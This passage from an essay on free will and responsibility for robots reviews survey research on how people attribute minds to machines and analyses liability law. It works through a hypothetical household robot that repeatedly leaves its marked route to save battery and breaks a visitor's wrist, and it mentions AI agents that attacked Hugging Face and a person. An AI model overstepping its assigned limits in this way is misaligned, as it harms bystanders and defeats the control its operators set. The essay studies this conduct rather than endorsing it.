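| Moral responsibility | No significant difference |
| Reasoning and reflection | No significant difference |
| Understanding minds | No significant difference |

The effect on free will was small and only just statistically significant. It fell from 0.31 to 0.003 points when the researchers adjusted for how much emotion each student thought the robots could feel. Sensations made no significant difference once emotions were accounted for. Nahmias and colleagues conclude that people expect a free agent to care about what it does. On this view, the delivery robot isn't free because nothing, including whether the medicine arrives, can matter to an agent that feels neither satisfaction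 nor disappointment.

The experiment doesn't establish this interpretation, though it is reasonable. The researchers varied whether the robots were conscious but didn't vary their emotions separately, so students might have decided that the robots were free and then rated them higher on guilt. A better test would describe one robot that sees colours but has no emotions and another that has both. The true effect of feeling may also be larger than 0.31 points, because many students apparently didn't believe the description. It stated that the conscious robots had sensations, yet it raised the sensation ratings by less than a point.

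In a version that the researchers left out of their main analysis, consciousness had no effect on what the robots did. Students rated these robots much like the other conscious ones. If the students understood the description, they care about feeling even when it plays no part in a choice, but the researchers suspect that the idea was too hard to explain.

Larger experiments have found a similar connection between sentience and autonomy, which is close to free will but not the same. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) described an AI to 2,702 people as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Calling it sentient made people see it as more autonomous, and this effect was stronger than the reverse. The connection with free will may also run in both directions. In the experiments reported in *Determinism and attributions of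 consciousness* (2020), whether prior causes determined an agent's behaviour affected whether people called it conscious. The effect seemed to depend partly on whether people thought the agent had free will or was responsible.

### Yes, no or don't know

List cites a survey in Astobiza (2023), *Do people believe that machines have minds and free will?*, as a sign that people generally don't think machines have free will. The survey had only 25 participants, all from Spain. They read that driving is unpredictable and that John is sitting in his autonomous vehicle without touching the steering wheel. They could answer only yes or no to the question "Did the autonomous vehicle act freely?" In the human version, John was touching the wheel, and the question was whether he acted freely.

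Participants credited the human with freedom more consistently than the car (p < 0.002), but Astobiza doesn't report how many answered yes. He warns that the sample was small and may not represent the wider population. The answers are also hard to interpret because neither John nor the car makes a decision in the story. A participant might say that the car didn't act freely either because they think it has no free will or because John told it where to go.

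A yes-or-no question also leaves no answer for people who are unsure. In *Realist, Anti-realist, or Agnostic?*, Thellman, Bergsten and colleagues (2026) offered a third answer in a pilot study of 66 Swedish speakers. They asked about "thoughts and intentions" and avoided the word "mind", which people may take to include feelings.

| Do robots have thoughts and intentions? | Today's robots | Robots in principle, including future ones |
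|---|---|---|
| Yes | 4.5% | 18.2% |
| Don't know | 24.2% | 30.3% |
| No | 71.2% | 51.5% |

Participants then rated claims about thinking, such as whether it requires a nervous system, and answered the question about robots in principle again. Sixty of the 66 gave the same answer as before. Those who said no often explained that robots only follow programs or lack a biological basis for thought. The sample was small and not representative, but the result suggests that a simple "no" in other surveys leaves out a good deal of uncertainty, and that many people who say no about today's robots haven't ruled out a yes for later ones.

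People can also talk about a mind without believing in it. Thellman and colleagues give the example of Donald Duck, who "thinks" that the chipmunks want to steal his pancakes. The delivery robot's owner might similarly say that it "wanted" to recharge while believing that it wants nothing. Other researchers have tentatively claimed that whether people believe a robot has a mind doesn't affect how they predict its behaviour. Datteri (2025) replies in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots* that the lack of evidence may be a good reason to check. If the claim is right, surveys have little bearing on List's test for agency, which is whether explaining a robot's behaviour by its goals works well. Such explanations could work just as well for an owner who regards the goals as fictional.

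### Language models that make choices

In *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions*, Chen, Kim and colleagues asked 470 American adults without expertise in AI to rate how capable language models are of 40 things, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (highly). They sorted the items into three groups, based mostly on an earlier study of how people attribute mental abilities.

| Group | Examples | Average rating |
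|---|---|---|
| Mind | Making choices, working toward a goal, remembering things | 4.68 |
| Heart | Holding beliefs, exercising self-restraint, telling right from wrong | 2.63 |
| Body | Having free will, having intentions, being conscious, getting hungry | 1.66 |

These are averages for whole groups, so the rating for free will alone may be somewhat higher or lower than 1.66. Still, people seem fairly willing to say that a language model makes choices and works towards goals, but much less willing to say that it has free will. Their ratings for free will were closer to those for being conscious than to those for making choices.

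The study also tested whether ratings depend on how language models are presented. One video, under five minutes long, portrayed them as companions and spoke in the style of an advertisement about a friend "who truly cares about you". It raised the average rating across all 40 items by about half a point, to 3.37, compared with 2.89 among participants who saw no video. The average was 2.80 after a video about predicting the next word and 2.90 after one about using language models as tools.

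*Theory of Mind about Large Language Models* (Stone, 2025), a study of 529 people, found that it made no difference whether a news story described a language model in human or computational terms. A news story may be less persuasive than a video that invites people to imagine a friendship, but the two studies differ too much to be sure.

### Whether a body changes the answers

In Stone's study, people rated ChatGPT above robots, infants and animals for thinking, but below adult humans. For experience, the capacity to feel, they rated it below everything except robots. These ratings suggest that a body by itself doesn't make people see a mind. But the word "robots" may have made people think of factory arms or robot vacuums, which differ from ChatGPT in much more than having a body.

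Experiments are more informative when they keep the robot's body the same and change its behaviour. Globeistan's *Human-like robots may be perceived as having mental states* describes an experiment in which people watched videos alongside a robot. In the human-like version, the robot reacted emotionally to the videos. In the machine-like version, researchers switched off the cameras in its eyes so that it couldn't maintain eye contact, and replaced its emotional reactions with a beep and repetitive movements. The robot had the same human-like body in both versions, but only the human-like behaviour made people more likely to rate its actions as intentional rather than programmed.

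In *I saw it on YouTube*, Kuster et al. showed 160 people online videos of Boston Dynamics robots and a Roomba vacuum cleaner and reached a similar conclusion. Their results suggest that unexpectedly human-like abilities may be a stronger sign of a mind than appearance, while appearance may attract more compassion. A system can also seem to have a mind without a body. The psychologist Clara Colombatto said in a University of Waterloo statement that conversation alone can lead people to attribute a mind to something that looks and works very differently from them.

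For blame, the nearest comparison is between AI assistants that communicate by speech and those that communicate by touch. Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame?* reports a study in which participants held AI assistants partly responsible for successes and failures, even while insisting that the assistants were only tools. They gave the assistants credit more often than blame, and the way an assistant communicated made no significant difference. This result may not apply to robots that can knock someone over, which are very different from an assistant that vibrates.

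Whether people blame a robot may also depend less on whether they think it can feel than whether they credit it with free will does. According to *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022), people judge machines more as they judge humans when they attribute more agency (the ability to plan and act) to the machines, but not when they attribute more experience (the ability to feel). This fits with Nahmias and colleagues' finding that describing robots as conscious raised ratings of free will but not of responsibility. But Shepherd's participants held the conscious robot more responsible, possibly because his description also made it better at deliberating.

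Researchers have also studied how a robot body affects empathy, for example in *Exploring the Effect of Robotic Embodiment and Empathetic Tone of LLMs* (2025). But someone can feel sorry for a robot that falls down the stairs without thinking it chose to fall. A direct test for free will would be to present the same language model in a robot body, as an animated figure on a screen and in a plain text window, have it make the same choice for the same stated reason in each case, and ask people whether it chose freely. None of the studies above did this. They give some reason to think human-like behaviour raises attributions of intention, but no good evidence that a body alone raises attributions of intention, free will or blame.

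### Common sense and List's three conditions

These attributions show how people use a concept and may help predict how people will behave, but they do not show whether a robot has the ability in question. If the delivery robot's owner watched the companion video, she might rate the robot's abilities higher afterward, even though its software had not changed. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, note that public beliefs about the experiences of language models often differ from expert opinion.

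Public opinion matters more for List's definition of free will than for his view of any particular robot, because he says his three conditions (goal-directed agency, alternatives and control over the action) capture a common-sense understanding. He cites research suggesting that people think a free choice requires a "fork in the road", which supports the condition about alternatives. But he holds that an agent can have free will without feeling anything, so if people think free will requires feeling, his account departs from common sense on that point.

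The surveys don't quite establish that people reject List's definition of free will. The free-will scale used by Nahmias and colleagues included statements about making choices, being able to do otherwise and having control, which are close to List's conditions. Students who gave unfeeling robots lower scores may have thought that free will requires feeling as well as these abilities. Or they may have thought that an unfeeling robot doesn't really make choices, in which case they could accept List's definition and disagree with him only about which robots meet it. The language-model ratings are ambiguous for the same reason. People rated the models fairly high on making choices but low on intentions and beliefs, which List also requires.

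A better survey would describe a robot that feels nothing but has beliefs and goals, compares two plans, could carry out either, and acts on the one it prefers. It would check that participants accepted each part of this description before asking whether the robot has free will. If most of them still said no, the ordinary idea of free will would require feeling in addition to these abilities.

Nahmias and colleagues think that anyone who rejects such a requirement should explain why people believe in it and why they are mistaken. List has the beginnings of an answer. Until recently, everything people knew that made complicated choices was an animal or a person, and probably had feelings, so they had no reason to separate making such choices from having feelings. On this explanation, people who spend years with capable robots they believe feel nothing should gradually become more willing to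 say those robots choose freely. If they don't, List could still use his definition to explain what robots do, but he would find it harder to claim that it is what most people mean by free will.

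## Who is responsible when a robot acts

If a robot injures someone, they will want to know who will pay their medical bills, whether or not they think the robot has free will.

### A broken wrist in the living room

Suppose a family bought the household robot, and a home-care company set it up and runs it for a monthly fee. The robot is supposed to keep to a marked route along the corridor. Over several weeks it has sometimes cut through the living room to reach its charger, and it has written in its notes that this uses less power. One afternoon its battery falls to 12 percent and it takes the shortcut again, knocking over a visitor who is kneeling to tie her shoe. She breaks her wrist.

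| Party | What it controlled | What it did not control |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model's training, and what it told the maker about the model's weaknesses | The robot's speed, sensors and surroundings |
| Maker | The body, the sensors, the top speed, the emergency stop, and which of the model's commands the motors obey | What the robot would write in its notes |
| Home-care company | The map, the marked route, the settings, and whether anyone reads the notes | The hardware and the model's weights |
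| Owner | The errand, the position of the charger, and whether the robot runs while guests are there | How the robot picks a route |
| Robot | The comparison of the two routes | Its goals, its speed limit, and whether anyone could stop it |

Who was at fault depends on what went wrong, so the table doesn't settle it. If the sensors sit too high to detect someone kneeling, the maker looks responsible. If the care company switched off the limit that kept the robot on its route because deliveries were slow, the company looks responsible. If the owner hung a towel over the camera, the owner may be. If the model received an instruction to stay on the route but didn't follow it, the developer would have to account for the failure, and so would the maker, since an ordinary program could have kept the robot out of the living room.

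An investigator could check all of this by examining the logs and the machine, without having to decide whether the robot could have done otherwise in any sense that philosophers dispute.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, imagined a very similar accident with a more advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog that could learn new ways of walking. In his example, the robot discovers that galloping saves battery power, gallops around the apartment and injures a small child. He asked whether the maker was responsible, or the parents who had switched the robot on, or nobody.

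Normally, he argued, responsibility follows control, and the maker passes control to the user through the operating manual. If someone uses a candle properly and still burns her house down, we hold her responsible, but if the candle explodes, we hold the manufacturer responsible, because candles aren't supposed to explode.

No manual can list what a machine will do after it has learned new behaviour. Matthias described how programmers lose control in stages. They can read an ordinary program line by line, but not what a neural network has learned. If the machine goes on learning while it works, they have to let it make mistakes, because it learns by trial and error. If it also moves around by itself, they may not hear about a fault until much later. He thought it unjust to hold people responsible for actions they could not sufficiently control, and unrealistic to expect society to give up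 such machines. We could therefore not justly hold anybody responsible for some accidents.

The household robot's weights stay the same, so it doesn't learn in quite the way Matthias mostly had in mind. But its notes have a similar effect, since nobody programmed the short cut.

Matthias's argument is weak where it moves from "nobody could have predicted this action" to "nobody had enough control". AIBO's designers could have limited its speed near people without foreseeing that it would gallop, because they only had to foresee that a robot looking for ways to save power might start moving dangerously. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, where he says that the maker of a learning elevator might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings.

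He also dismisses statistics, on the grounds that knowing how often a machine works well is no guarantee against errors. That is true, but people are often responsible for risks that they can only describe statistically. If a company knows that its robots knock someone over once in every ten thousand trips, it can't say who will be next, but it has still decided to sell them. (The rate is invented.)

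The remaining gap covers harm that no reasonable precaution would have prevented. Even then, the absence of anyone to blame may not be a serious problem. Matthias himself gives the example of a technician who loses a remote-controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm through no fault of her own. Society shares the cost of such accidents through taxes and insurance.

### Nyholm's reply

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, the paper List replied to, thinks philosophers find these gaps because they picture machines as acting alone. He agrees that a self-driving car is a fairly sophisticated agent. It pursues a destination, follows traffic rules and gives way to anyone entitled to stop it. A small child who rakes leaves because a parent told her to acts in much the same way. But the car and the child cannot yet defend their actions, or change them in response to criticism,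 as a responsible adult can.

Nyholm imagines an adult and a child robbing a bank. The child holds the gun and does most of the work. We still hold the adult responsible, because he started and supervised the robbery and is the only fully responsible agent involved. Nyholm thinks cars and military robots likewise take part in collaborations that people start, supervise and manage.

The household robot complicates the comparison because it can defend its short cut in fluent English. But the experiments on models' stated reasons leave it doubtful whether that defence would have much to do with why the robot took the short cut.

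Nyholm suggests five questions for finding the people responsible. For the broken wrist, the answers might be these:

| Nyholm's question | Answer in this case |
|---|---|
| Who supervises the machine? | The care company, on paper |
| Who can start it, take over or stop it? | The owner, if she is in the room, and the care company from a distance |
| Whose preferences does it follow in how it moves? | The maker's and the care company's |
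| Who is best placed to observe it? | The owner at home, and the care company through the logs |
| Who understands, at least roughly, how it works? | The maker |

He also says that the traveller in such a car chooses the goal, while the car company decides how to reach it. This distinction counts against holding the household robot's owner responsible, because she asked for medicine upstairs, not for a short cut through the living room.

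The answers don't all identify the same party, and Nyholm doesn't claim they always will. He calls it very difficult to say which people are *most* responsible when they aren't obviously working together. de Jong (2019) replies in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* that worries about gaps are therefore still justified. This seems fair, because the family has probably never dealt with the model developer, so it's hard to call them collaborators. Nyholm gives good reasons to think some human is responsible, but the visitor needs to know which one.

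A person can also be named as a robot's supervisor without being able to control it. After a driver died in a Tesla on autopilot in 2016, the company said that the customer was "always in control and responsible". Earlier that year, Google had admitted some responsibility when one of its cars hit a bus. Like Tesla, the care company might say in its contract that the owner supervises the robot at all times, but she couldn't have stopped it if she was asleep upstairs.

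Nyholm accepts that a real responsibility gap could open if people lost control of a machine altogether. But losing control can be somebody's fault. During the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI did not know for a while what its agents were doing, but it had started them and left a connection open.

### The dog and its owner

Martela, who thinks that today's agents have free will, compares them with dogs. If a dog attacks a child, he told ZME Science, we blame the dog and try to teach it not to attack people. But the owner is still responsible, and has to train the dog or keep it out of situations where it can misbehave. Similarly, he says, we can blame an AI drone even though its developer is mainly responsible.

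The comparison with a dog shows that we can blame a machine without excusing any person, but it fits a household robot less well in two ways. A dog's owner trains it and decides where it goes, while different parties do these jobs for the robot. The robot's manufacturer can also change the behaviour of every robot it has sold by sending out an update, which a breeder can't do with dogs.

According to Aalto University's press release on the same research, however, moral responsibility "may move from the AI developer to the AI agent itself". If this means that the developer would become less responsible, it contradicts the dog comparison. It is also doubtful, because when two people burgle a house together, each is responsible for the burglary, and neither is less to blame because the other took part.

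Martela says in the press release that free will is not enough for moral responsibility, and List agrees. List adds that free will is a matter of description and explanation, whereas responsibility is normative. So the robot could have chosen the short cut freely and still not deserve blame. But List thinks AI systems with free will might eventually become candidates for responsibility. To qualify, the household robot would at least have to understand that a visitor's safety matters more than a little battery power, and let this affect where it drives.

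Blaming the robot may also have little practical effect. A scolded dog may behave better next time, but the owner's scolding of the robot goes into its running record and may be gone by the next day. A lasting correction usually requires somebody to edit the robot's instructions, restrict its route or retrain the model.

### Does the word "agent" shift the blame?

A company whose robot has hurt someone might want people to blame the robot. In *Agents without Agency*, a paper from a 2025 conference on AI, ethics and society, Timaite and Castelle warn that talk of AI "agents" could move blame away from the companies that build them. In their view, something becomes an agent when people treat it as accountable, for instance by praising or blaming it and by expecting it to give reasons. Agency is therefore not a property inside the machine.

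Six influential definitions of agents from AI research in the mid-1990s all included control over the agent's own behaviour, but only one mentioned any kind of accountability. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, similarly notes that AI researchers often describe agents without assuming any robust moral responsibility. An engineer can therefore call a robot an agent and mean only that it pursues goals, while her listeners think she means that it is morally responsible for what it does.

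*AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) denies that AI systems have any meaningful agency, and says that calling them independent agents only diverts attention from the organisations that program, buy and deploy them. It adds that even the randomness in ChatGPT's answers is a decision its developers made. Verschure, reasoning from his six capacities, also thinks that the security incidents of 2026 point to failures by developers rather than to machines with a will of their own.

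Blame-shifting of this kind happens. The anonymous operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh said it had acted on its own, although the operator had designed most of its routine. But nobody has shown how much calling a system an "agent" contributes to blame-shifting. In 2016, Tesla put the responsibility on its customer without having to blame the car. Survey results are mixed. People in one study held AI assistants partly responsible for failures, while respondents in another, cited in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023), tended to hold developers responsible for what robots did.

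Chan and colleagues describe AI systems as increasingly agentic, but insist that this "in no way shifts moral responsibility" from people to the system. Timaite and Castelle criticise them for treating agency as something a machine can have more or less of. But Chan and colleagues are right that calling a system agentic doesn't make people less responsible. The robot may have picked the short cut, and its maker may still be at fault for setting its top speed too high. One can accept List's whole account of free will and still hold the maker responsible. Timaite and Castelle worry that the public, or a jury, won't separate the question of whether a robot is an agent from the question of who is responsible.

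A person can also be blamed too quickly. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of an instinct to look for a human scapegoat when a complex system fails, and says that in a system of many agents the chain of responsibility may have no single end. In the case of the broken wrist, the obvious scapegoat would be the care-company technician who last changed the settings, even if her employer had given her ten minutes to do the job.

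### Should the robot be a legal person?

Companies can own property, sign contracts and pay damages, although hardly anyone thinks a company feels anything. Some people have proposed giving certain robots a similar legal status. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider eventually making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for repairing the damage they cause.

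The visitor would benefit because she could claim against one defendant with money or insurance, without first finding out which of four parties made the mistake. She could also claim if nobody had made one, which would deal with what remains of Matthias's gap.

The comparison with companies has some philosophical support. List says that companies and other well-organised groups arguably meet his three conditions for free will too, and he cites the philosopher Kendy Hess, who holds that they act freely and are morally responsible. This makes it harder to reject legal status for robots merely because they are artificial. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* describes how that status might develop gradually, with the law treating an AI agent first as an artefact, then as a minor and only later as a responsible individual.

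The main objection is that the robot may not have enough money to cover the harm it causes. Suppose the visitor's treatment and lost wages come to €30,000 and the robot's account holds €5,000. If she can sue only the robot, she is left €25,000 short, and the companies avoid paying that amount. Timaite and Castelle call this way of avoiding liability "agency washing". If the law also lets her sue the companies, she can recover the rest from them, but then the robot's legal status gives her little that compulsory insurance wouldn't.

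Under vicarious liability, the law already holds an employer responsible for harm that an employee causes at work. Timaite and Castelle cite legal scholars who think this could also work for an AI agent, which they describe as "inherently insolvent". The European Parliament has also moved away from its earlier idea, stating in 2020 that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience.

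### What present law would ask

In the European Union, the visitor's claim against the companies would probably rest on the revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853). It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The rules based on the 1985 directive still apply to a robot sold earlier.

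Under the new rules, the visitor has to prove that the robot was defective, that she was harmed and that the defect caused the harm. She doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless, and it doesn't matter that she never bought the robot. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. When judging this, courts must consider the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after the sale. So the maker can't defend itself just by saying that the robot learned the short cut on its own.

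The directive treats software as a product, so the model developer may be liable for a defective component, alongside the maker. The care company could count as a manufacturer if it substantially modified the robot. Otherwise its liability, like the owner's, depends mainly on national negligence rules. If the robot was defective, the maker owes the visitor full compensation even if the owner's towel over the camera contributed to the accident. The maker may be able to recover some of that money from the owner.

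Two other provisions are relevant to Matthias's problem. A court may presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. This could help the visitor, who can't inspect billions of weights. A maker can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the best scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless the member state has excluded this defence. The maker's own failure to predict the defect isn't enough. The defence looks weak here because a few weeks of trials in furnished rooms would probably have revealed the short cut.

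The Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which applies from 20 January 2027, governs how companies design machines but does not determine who compensates injured people. If a machine has self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy, the regulation requires that its control system not make it act beyond its defined task and movement space. Driving through the living room could well break that rule.

Lawyers would first argue about whether a model with fixed weights and changing notes counts as "self-evolving". They would also argue about whether a medicine-carrying robot is one of the many household appliances that the regulation leaves out and other EU safety rules cover. If the regulation applies and the robot did not comply with it, the visitor's claim becomes easier to prove, because courts presume a defect when a product violates a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.

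In the United States, the answer depends largely on the state. Laws in Idaho (since 2022), North Dakota (since 2023) and Utah (since 2024) deny legal personhood to artificial intelligence. The visitor can't sue the robot there, but she can sue the companies or the owner under the ordinary rules on carelessness and defective products. The personhood laws don't determine which of them should pay.

A court in the United States or Europe would ask about the robot's sensors, speed limits, warnings and settings. It would not have to decide whether the robot has free will. The answers to its questions would be the same whether the robot was a free agent in List's sense or an elaborate robot vacuum.

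### Where free will could still matter

A robot's maker could try to argue that the robot's own free choice broke the chain of causation between the maker's carelessness and the harm. In many legal systems, a free and deliberate act by another person can break that chain. If I leave a ladder outside and a burglar uses it to get into the house next door and attack my neighbour, the burglar is usually responsible for the attack, not me.

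The maker's argument that the robot's free choice relieves it of liability would probably fail. Where the law doesn't recognise the robot as a person, its choice can't count as another person's intervening act. Employers also don't escape liability just because their employees chose freely. And because the maker built the robot to choose routes, the maker should have guarded against bad choices of route. But the argument would be more persuasive to a jury that believed the robot really was free, and even more so if a legislature had made the robot a legal person.

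Free will matters more directly to whether anyone should resent the robot or demand an apology from it. On List's view, this would make sense only if the robot had both free will and moral understanding. At present, the owner can wipe the robot's memory right after an accident, and the law treats this much like a repair, apart from any duty to preserve evidence. If a later robot could deserve blame, people could also blame it unfairly, so someone would have to hear its account before erasing its memory.
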